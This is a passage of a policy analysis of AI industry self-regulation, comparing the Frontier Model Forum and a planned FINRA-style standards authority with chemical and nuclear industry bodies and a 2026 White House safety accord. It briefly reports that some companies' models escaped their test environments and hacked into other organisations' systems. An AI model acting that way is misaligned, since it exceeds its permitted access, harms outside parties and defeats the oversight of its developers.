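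This is policy advice in the ordinary sense, even if it is not legally lobbying. It is also what an industry hoping to avoid a new regulator would want. One good reason for the advice is that a new institution would take time to win companies' trust. But Meserole's account weakens the case for relying on the existing channels. He argued in his testimony that the hacking skills of models such as Mythos had followed a trend visible for nearly two years, yet policymakers knew relatively little about it. The companies had founded the Forum three years earlier partly to keep policymakers informed.

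The Forum's May 2026 brief also favors its members in places. It recommends that companies help define which incidents they must report, that deadlines leave time for proper analysis, and that warning a competitor about a flaw should not automatically create a duty to tell a regulator. The last recommendation is sensible, because companies might otherwise stop warning each other, but it would also leave regulators unaware of some failures. In slides for a workshop that NIST, the US standards agency, held two days later, the Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

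Commercial interest is clearest in the Forum's work on adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model without permission. This creates a safety risk because it copies the model's abilities but not its safeguards. It also lets Chinese developers catch up cheaply with the Forum's members. The Forum published its brief on distillation on 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic published a post on stopping such attacks and 11 days after OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee about the problem. Meserole later told the subcommittee that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail unless the government also dealt with distillation. The Forum's safety argument may well be right, but it supports something its members wanted anyway.

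The Forum is not a lobbying vehicle, despite its one brief on distillation. Six of its 33 publications are policy items, all of them publicly available comments or testimony. It is not much of a research venture either, because its budget is too small and most of its publications organise knowledge its members already have.

The Frontier Model Forum most resembles a professional standards club, in which competitors agree on terms and methods and exchange information that they would not give to outsiders. Applicants must show, among other things, that they support outside evaluations and independent research on AI's effects on society. Meserole also testified about a draft American standard for managing frontier AI risks under INCITS, an information technology standards body, and added that the Forum contributes to such efforts.

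This role has grown since 2024. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the only binding federal measure, and the threat of federal regulation receded. The members signed their sharing agreement two months later, and the Forum published more that year than in the year before. If the companies were cooperating mainly to forestall regulation, their effort should have fallen. This evidence is not conclusive, because European and state laws were still on the way, and the steady fee of about $500,000 suggests that each company was maintaining its contribution rather than raising it.

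The Forum lacks a way to check whether members meet its standard, which a standards body usually needs. It asks for evidence when a company applies, but its public documents describe no regular inspection after that and no penalty for a member whose framework is weak. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, but it was still a member that November and helped launch the jailbreak framework.

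## Industry self-regulation in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical and nuclear power industries each organised a safety effort after a disaster. During the 1990s the chemical industry's programme did not regularly inspect its members, and as far as is publicly known, neither does the Frontier Model Forum. Nuclear power companies created a body that inspects and grades every American plant.

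### Why rivals might police each other

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Lenox (2003) reports in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that other chemical companies' shares fell too. The proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

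*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites Barnett and King's (2008) finding that the Bhopal disaster increased the risk of sanctions against the whole chemical industry before the companies created their joint programme. This timing suggests that the companies organised to protect their shared reputation. Nuclear power companies had a similar reason. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their support for self-regulation to the recognition that one company's actions affect all the others.

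Suppose an industry has ten companies. An accident at one of them would cost it 100 and cost each of the other nine 20, through lost trust and stricter laws. Precautions costing 150 would prevent the accident. The company won't take them on its own, because it would save only 100, but the industry would save 280. Its rivals therefore have a reason to make it act, and each would pay up to 20 for inspections that made it take the precautions.

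Suppose instead that the same total loss is spread across 180 rivals. Each loses only 1, so none will pay much to inspect anyone, and each hopes the others will pay for it.

A shared reputation can also lead an industry to spend money on publicity. King and Lenox compare chemical companies with fishermen. If one fisherman overfishes, the others catch less, but one chemical company's pollution harms another only if the public hears about it and blames the industry. A trade association can therefore protect its members by changing public opinion while the pollution continues.

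### Responsible Care

In October 1989, members of the US chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, ratified a programme called Responsible Care. The association had about 180 members, which together made most of the country's chemicals. Every member had to adopt the programme, though a company could avoid it by leaving the association. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, products and relations with neighbours.

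The codes told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. For example, they required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

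Campaigners struggled to get basic information from facilities in the programme. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 of them and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about one in ten answered all nine. The association introduced peer reviews in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to give the required information.

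Some scholars thought the programme could work without penalties. They expected that chief executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, staff would absorb new values, and companies would learn from each other at the association's many workshops. Others expected companies to join for protection and then do little. A member that had an accident could tell a court or a journalist that it had followed accepted practice, and this protection was most valuable to the companies most likely to have accidents.

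King and Lenox found that large, well-known companies that specialised in chemicals were more likely to take part, as expected of companies with the most to lose from a bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others of their size and sector were also more likely to take part. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. At least one programme tended to attract dirtier firms and another cleaner ones. According to Lenox's summary of the study, the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules, and the less successful ones did not. Four programmes are too few to prove that expulsion kept polluters away.

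So far there is little sign of this problem at the Forum, whose members scored well above other companies on the White House commitments. Its entry conditions may help.

### What happened to pollution and accidents

To test whether Responsible Care reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories have reported their emissions to the government since 1987. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. About 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990 and about 160 by 1996.

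The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of each type and size would normally emit and measured how far each plant was above or below that estimate.

Members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, partly because this method relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. They therefore cautioned against concluding that the programme had slowed its members' improvement, but were more confident that it had not accelerated it.

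They also compared the years before and after the programme began. Other things being equal, the average non-member's annual cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and the average member's by only about 2. The gap remained when they allowed for lasting differences between firms. One possible explanation is that campaigners turned to the companies outside the programme. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a trade association could have pointed to real progress that its programme had not caused.

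In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants in the programme emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the difference is equivalent to almost four years of cuts.

The economists tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, partly by using conditions at a company's other plants. If local pressure forced Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme would become cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure should not directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. This assumption fails if companies copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. The exact figure is also uncertain.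 Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7–9% in pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

The best evidence for the programme is that it reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that taking part reduced accidents by about three a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. A different statistical method gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, but even that would have saved $180 million a year.

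A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from toxic emissions falls on other people. Companies therefore had good reason to use advice on preventing explosions even if nobody required it. If AI companies behave the same way, a joint body that can't penalize its members can still help them protect their models from thieves and attackers, which each company already wants to do. It would do much less to make them delay a profitable release for the public's sake.

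The safety benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members between 1995 and 2010, either because only the early members had improved or because the rest of the industry had caught up.

### What outside certification changed

The chemical industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it replied to Lenox's research by saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member also needed independent auditors to certify its management system, and the first round of certification ended in 2007.

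Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions in data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on accidents either. These results suggest that the lack of independent checks was not the main problem, since certification should have helped if it were.

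The auditors may have been wrong to check companies' management systems instead of their environmental performance. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, the 2013 draft of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's emissions study, explains that certification required companies to have systems for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but no particular level of performance. A plant with high emissions could pass as long as it managed them in the approved way. The Illinois audits of AI developers will have a similar weakness, since each company writes its own framework.

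Another possible explanation is that the law had overtaken the programme. According to the same draft, laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The association gave avoiding costly government rules as one reason for the programme, according to Lenox. If the companies wanted to forestall regulation, they did not succeed for long, though the programme may have delayed some laws or influenced their content.

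Members did get easier treatment from one regulator. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned safety inspections than other chemical plants, and that the ones they did receive may have been more lenient. Their overall chance of being inspected was no lower. But planned inspections, unlike the others, do not depend on a plant's current performance, so inspectors seem to have treated membership itself as a sign of good conduct, even though it was not one, at least for pollution.

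### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The nuclear industry responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). A panel set up by President Carter had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Like the Forum, INPO gets its money and its board from its members, but its directors are chief executives and other senior managers. A presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes INPO as "not an advocate" and says it works only on nuclear safety.

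INPO works roughly as follows:

1. The companies help write its performance standards and commit to meeting them.
2. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies inspect each plant and report to its chief executive.
3. INPO gives the plant a numerical grade, which it keeps confidential, and follows up on problems.
4. At an annual conference, the chief executives meet in a closed session and see the plants ranked from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*.

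James Ellis of INPO, in slides explaining why the system works, listed insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the things that hold plants to account. A poor grade can therefore cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive. The blogger Jack Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that a federal liability law in effect makes the plants insure one another. If so, an accident at one plant costs the others money even if the public blames only its owner.

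The NRC can close a plant, a power INPO lacks. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat of NRC action makes INPO's confidentiality less of a problem than it would be at a body with no regulator behind it. Plant staff can speak frankly to INPO's inspectors, and a company that ignores the inspectors risks having INPO tell the government.

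Rees judged INPO a surprising success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). According to King and Lenox, Rees claimed it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. Later writers mostly agree. Comparing nuclear and financial regulation, Wolak and Taylor attribute part of the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk to INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* said INPO's oversight goes "well beyond what the NRC does".

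The evidence on nuclear power is weaker than the evidence on chemicals. Much of the praise for INPO comes from people who worked for or with it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in a draft that in concentrated industries nearly every company tends to join such a programme at about the same time, which leaves no similar group of non-members for comparison. Nuclear plants could have become safer because of INPO, federal regulation, growing experience or the shock of Three Mile Island, and nobody has a good way to separate these causes.

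INPO has worked alongside the industry's regulator, the NRC, for more than 45 years without replacing it, and the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) names INPO as a co-author. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for the oil industry. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

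### The conditions for effective self-regulation

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes discipline their members with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. They also judge compliance clearly and impartially, often with the help of outsiders. Together with the importance of a shared reputation, this suggests five conditions:

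| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable performance | Plants reported their emissions to the government | INPO grades each plant | Companies choose most of their own safety tests |
| Shared reputation | The public did not tell companies apart | An accident at one plant threatens all of them | Legislators often respond to one company's incident by pressing them all |
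| Penalties or expulsion | The association expelled nobody | A poor grade can raise insurance costs | The Forum describes no penalty for weak practice |
| Outside inspection | Companies assessed themselves | Experts from other companies visit | Illinois will not require audits until 2028 |
| Credible regulator | Members got fewer planned inspections | The NRC can close a plant | State regulators can issue fines but cannot stop a release |

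The chemical industry had a shared reputation and unusually good data from the government's inventory, but these were not enough. Adding outside certification later produced no measurable improvement either. Penalties and a strong regulator are therefore the most likely explanations for INPO's better record, but the two industries differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, argue that joining a voluntary scheme reduces the pressure on a company, because regulators and campaigners focus on other companies, but exposes it to accusations of hypocrisy if it keeps polluting heavily. They tested this on a US government scheme that began in 1991 and covered 17 toxic chemicals. In their preferred sample, taking part led plants above a certain level of emissions to pollute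 55% less than they otherwise would have, and plants below that level to pollute 113% more. They did not find the increase in their full sample, so this finding is less certain.

An industry body usually needs outside help to punish its members. Lenox notes that antitrust regulators would object if competitors fined one another, and a company can always leave a voluntary scheme. INPO avoids these problems because insurers and the NRC impose the most serious penalties. Governments can also give an industry body legal powers, as the United States has done with FINRA, which oversees brokers.

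Expulsion would be an awkward penalty for the Forum to impose. Members probably benefit most from the confidential warnings they get about weaknesses in their models. Expelling a careless company would cut it off from those warnings and could make its models more dangerous.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The small number of leading AI companies should make self-regulation easier. The Forum has six members, compared with 27 at INPO and about 180 in the chemical association, so each has more to lose from an accident at another and can more easily watch the rest. But if one of the six left, the Forum would lose a large part of the industry it is meant to represent. Important developers such as xAI have not joined.

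Competition is a bigger obstacle. According to King and Lenox, government regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies, so one could help another run its reactors better without losing much business. AI companies sell similar products to the same customers, who can often switch quickly. In the example of ten companies, each rival lost 20 when one had an accident. If customers who switched also brought a rival 25, it would gain 5 overall and have no reason to pay for inspections.

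Which effect is larger probably depends on the accident. When the government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market in June 2026, Anthropic's customers had reason to turn to its competitors. But the benefit to OpenAI was limited, because the government asked it to restrict its own new model two weeks later. A disaster that killed many people would be more likely to bring strict rules for all AI companies. Shared reputation may therefore give these companies a reason to cooperate on the worst risks but little reason to police each other's everyday failures.

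AI models also change much faster than reactors or chemical plants. An INPO inspector can return to the same reactor for decades and see whether managers fixed the problems. An AI company may replace a model within months, before inspectors have finished assessing it, and the new model may have abilities that nobody tested for in the old one. Inspectors would therefore need to examine how a company develops and tests its models as well as each finished product. This approach carries a risk seen in the chemical industry, where a company can have an approved management system and still have poor results.

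AI has no agreed measure of harm, and this may be the hardest difference to overcome. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because thousands of factories had to report their emissions by the pound, and they still needed elaborate adjustments for toxicity, size and sector. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, and researchers cannot count the worst outcomes because they have not happened.

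The incident reports that California now requires and the Forum's jailbreak ratings could become partial substitutes. But companies would have to classify incidents consistently, and a company that looked harder for problems would report more of them. King and Lenox had the same difficulty with chemicals, since members of Responsible Care might have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. However, they could compare about 1,500 firms. The Forum has six members, and only a handful of similar companies are outside it, so even perfect data on AI incidents would probably not show whether membership makes a company safer.

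## The 2026 White House accord and the plan for an industry standards authority

In September 2026 six AI companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and three of them were planning an industry body to set safety standards. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and can inspect its members, fine them and put them out of business. Whether an AI body could do the same depends on where FINRA gets its power.

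### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that brokerage firms pay for. It is also a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes and enforces rules for its members. Its power comes from federal securities law, which works roughly like this:

1. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, and must also join FINRA.
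2. FINRA drafts rules and files them with the SEC, which invites public comments. Most rules need the SEC's approval before they take effect.
3. FINRA's examiners inspect firms and can demand their records.
4. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rules. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.
5. The SEC inspects FINRA itself, and can penalise it for failing to enforce the rules.

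Compulsory membership makes the penalties work, because members would leave a voluntary body rather than accept a penalty larger than the value of belonging to it. Suppose FINRA fines a broker $1 million. The broker will pay if expulsion would put it out of business, at a loss of $5 million. But if membership were voluntary and worth only $200,000 to the broker, as a badge that reassures customers, it would leave instead.

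A private body can hold only some of this power. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

Public supervision has not always made the industry's regulator do its job either. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD, FINRA's predecessor, had failed to act against dealers who coordinated the prices they quoted on the Nasdaq market. After that case, people from outside the industry had to hold a majority of board seats. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has now asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority again. The AI companies may therefore be copying a model that is about to lose one of its protections against industry control.

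### From a federal watchdog to an industry plan

OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules in early June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says the plan would have Congress write state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law and then override the states. The plan would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body.

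Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models had got out of their test environments and in some cases had broken into other organisations' systems.

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on FINRA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, so the body would initially lack anything like FINRA's power over its members. Once the process had proved effective, companies would have to take part to release a model in the United States.

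Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts to review the models under federal oversight. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire excellent researchers and pay for a lot of computing power. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both praised the idea, as did Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

The Trump administration was already working on something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would have given AI companies and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards.

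The plan was partly a response to complaints. Anthropic and OpenAI thought the government's restrictions on their models that June were excessive, and a permanent regulator would have been more predictable. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking.

The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. A Chinese-language account, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true. 李 also reports that the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

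On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

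### What the authority would do

The account by 李 gives four planned functions. The authority would:

- support tests of new models by outside organisations before release
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- certify independent auditors

Certifying auditors may turn out to be the most important of these. A company subject to the Illinois audits could cite the authority's certificate as proof that its auditor was competent. If the certificate were easy to get, the legal duty would be less effective. The authority could therefore influence how a state law works in practice without lobbying legislators.

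The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the working group thought it lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to add their own tests. The companies also had not decided who could join or how to divide the work with CAISI, and they had not explained how the authority would enforce its standards.

The authority's scope was also undecided. The authority would determine which models were powerful enough to need assessment, and the companies did not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models. Those developers could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that these developers would then face rules they had no part in writing.

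Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; and Sriram Krishnan, who left his job as a White House AI adviser in June. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He used to be a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which helps fund the campaign against state AI laws. Choosing him might reassure the administration more than the authority's critics.

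The possible scientific advisers had closer ties to the work. Beth Barnes founded METR, which might want the authority's certificate. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Few people understand these tests well, so some conflicts of interest are probably unavoidable, but the authority would need rules for handling them. The working group had not yet contacted everyone on its list, and some candidates may since have dropped out of consideration.

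The three companies already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, so it is not obvious why they needed a new organisation. One likely reason is that the Forum cannot check its members' work, whereas the authority might test models or approve the people who test them. A smaller group can also agree faster. But someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would help, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry.

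By early December the companies had not publicly announced a launch.

### The White House accord

Five days after The Information's report, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Earlier that day, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The list omits Forum members Microsoft and Amazon and includes xAI and Nvidia, which have never joined the Forum.

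Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They look for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and try to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
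3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their risk controls similarly. The idea is that staff under pressure to release a product should not be the only people who decide whether it is safe.

The outside audit goes further than the White House commitments of 2023, which included expert testing of models but no auditor to judge a company's controls. The forestalling model predicts that companies will leave out expensive duties like this one, so the accord is some evidence against that model. However, an audit that goes to a company's own board is much less of a burden than one that a regulator can act on, because the company can keep embarrassing findings private and no official can use them to impose a fine.

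The auditor would also have little to measure a company against. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they signed before the standards existed. A company could pass by following weak procedures carefully, as chemical plants could under Responsible Care.

The accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the signatories committed to them regardless. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls this reference to future laws vague and describes the accord as Washington's formal adoption of industry self-regulation.

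Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely finished, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Signing the accord reveals little about any one company, because a company with a poor safety record could sign as easily as one with a better record. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Meta and xAI had rejected all or most of the European Union's code of practice but signed the accord, most likely because it demanded less of them.

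Little public evidence shows whether the companies have kept to the accord. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic may satisfy the third layer, but the company had its own reasons for letting them in, including its stock market listing. Because the audit reports go to the companies' boards, outsiders could not tell whether a signatory was complying fully or ignoring the accord.

### The Senate bill that failed the same day

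While the executives were in Washington, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would reportedly have made safety reviews mandatory. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he asked the Senate on 29 September to approve it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

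The forestalling theory probably doesn't explain the failure of AI safety legislation in the Senate, because talks had stalled before the voluntary pledge was signed. Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and had been negotiating a different AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported before dawn on the day of the signing that those talks were at a standstill. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election.

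Unanimous consent is also a poor measure of support. Senators use it mostly for bills that nobody opposes, and at least one senator would probably have objected to an ambitious safety law even if no company had signed anything.

The accord may have mattered more to leaders looking for a reason to wait. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who appeared beside Trump and the executives that day, promised "steady hands" but no legislation. But neither Congress nor the president had been in a hurry before the accord. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Trump had dismissed some warnings about AI as hoaxes.

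The industry knew that the accord did not end the threat of regulation. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, found industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress three days after the signing. Senators had also been considering a draft bill from mid-September that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block dangerous models, while overriding state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

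### How the arrangements compare

| | White House accord | Planned authority | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Six companies, by choice | Undecided, with Meta probably outside the first round | Compulsory for nearly all firms that trade securities for the public |
| Enforcement | Left to each company's board | Undecided | Inspections, fines, suspension and expulsion |
| Public supervision | None | None planned | The SEC approves rules, hears appeals and inspects FINRA |
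| Funding | No common fund | Not announced, though Hassabis wanted mostly industry money for his version | Member firms |
| Disclosure | Audit reports go to the board | Rules for reporting incidents, with public access undecided | Disciplinary records of firms and brokers are public |

Like FINRA, the planned authority would be an industry body with detailed rules. Unlike FINRA, it would have no law requiring companies to join and no government agency supervising it, as the SEC supervises FINRA. It would therefore be closer to the Forum with an inspection department. Its penalties could not exceed the value of membership, because a company could leave instead of accepting them.

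Membership might become valuable even without a law. Insurers could charge uncertified developers more, as they do for nuclear plants with poor grades, and banks or hospitals could refuse to buy uncertified models. A company that earned billions from such customers would hesitate to leave. But these pressures depend on customers trusting the certificate, and they would be weaker for a developer that gives its models away.

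Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organisations, and the SEC must approve their rules. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that one small exchange filed proposed AI safety rules on 1 December. They would require an annual independent examination and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards. Unlike the AI companies' plan, this proposal would involve a public agency and require disclosure, but a company that disliked the rules could list its shares on another exchange.

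### The case for and against a private regulator

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, former Treasury official Graham Steele argues that a self-regulatory organisation could do part of the job but never all of it. He warns of a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

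Defenders of the industry plan can point out that Congress has not passed a broader framework and that the White House told the companies to start without one. A private body could begin testing models within months, and a public regulator could later take over its methods. That is a reasonable argument for starting, but it doesn't resolve Steele's worry about what happens next. If legislators come to see the authority as sufficient, they may never create the public regulator that was supposed to follow.

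Steele's argument therefore applies more strongly to the industry's plan than to Hassabis's original proposal, which included federal oversight. The example of FINRA also supports the argument, because FINRA has always operated under a public agency.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had proposed a public alternative in August. Under its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a government regulator would set the safety standards, drawing on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent research. If a danger appeared that the standards did not cover, the government could intervene at once, subject to quick court review. The regulator could raise the standards but never lower them, which would stop companies from weakening the rules over time. That restriction could also make an early mistake hard to correct, a serious drawback when nobody yet knows how best to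 test these models.

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy thought that a FINRA-like body could work if it reported to the SEC. They were less worried about the choice of such a body than about its design, above all its funding. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them, and some very risky bonds got excellent ratings. An AI regulator that depended on developers' money would face a similar temptation to be lenient.

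They suggest that money from outside the industry pay for the specifications that define what counts as safe, while the companies pay for shared testing equipment. This division could be affordable because writing specifications costs far less than running large tests. Cost is still a concern, because Hassabis wanted industry funding on the grounds that the work is expensive, and companies and philanthropists have so far raised little together through the AI Safety Fund.

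A bond issuer that disliked its credit rating could switch to another agency. A broker cannot leave FINRA for a more lenient rival, so FINRA can fine the firms that fund it. The AI authority would have the rating agencies' problem, because its members could leave and could also choose among the auditors it certified. Assigning auditors to companies would keep them from picking lenient ones, but not from leaving the authority.

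The Council on Foreign Relations experts raise other difficulties that changing the funding would not fix. Developers currently decide, one release at a time, what outside testers can see. The results of some tests would be national secrets, and a body with early access to every leading model would be an obvious target for spies. Governments in Europe and Asia might not accept an American industry group's verdict. The science of testing is also unsettled, and a certificate can be out of date as soon as a company updates its model. Some of these problems would affect a government regulator just as much, although a government can demand access and protect secrets by law.

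Advocates of private governance would avoid a single regulator. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that government license several private bodies, which would compete to certify developers. Joining would be optional, but certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks that competition would show which methods work, and that a central regulator could not adapt fast enough.

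The incentive to join depends on how much developers fear being sued. For example, a company that expected misuse claims to cost it $50 million a year would join if certification cost $20 million. It would stay out if courts seldom awarded damages and the expected cost of claims was only $5 million. Like other voluntary arrangements, the scheme thus relies on an outside threat, but here the threat is lawsuits rather than legislation.

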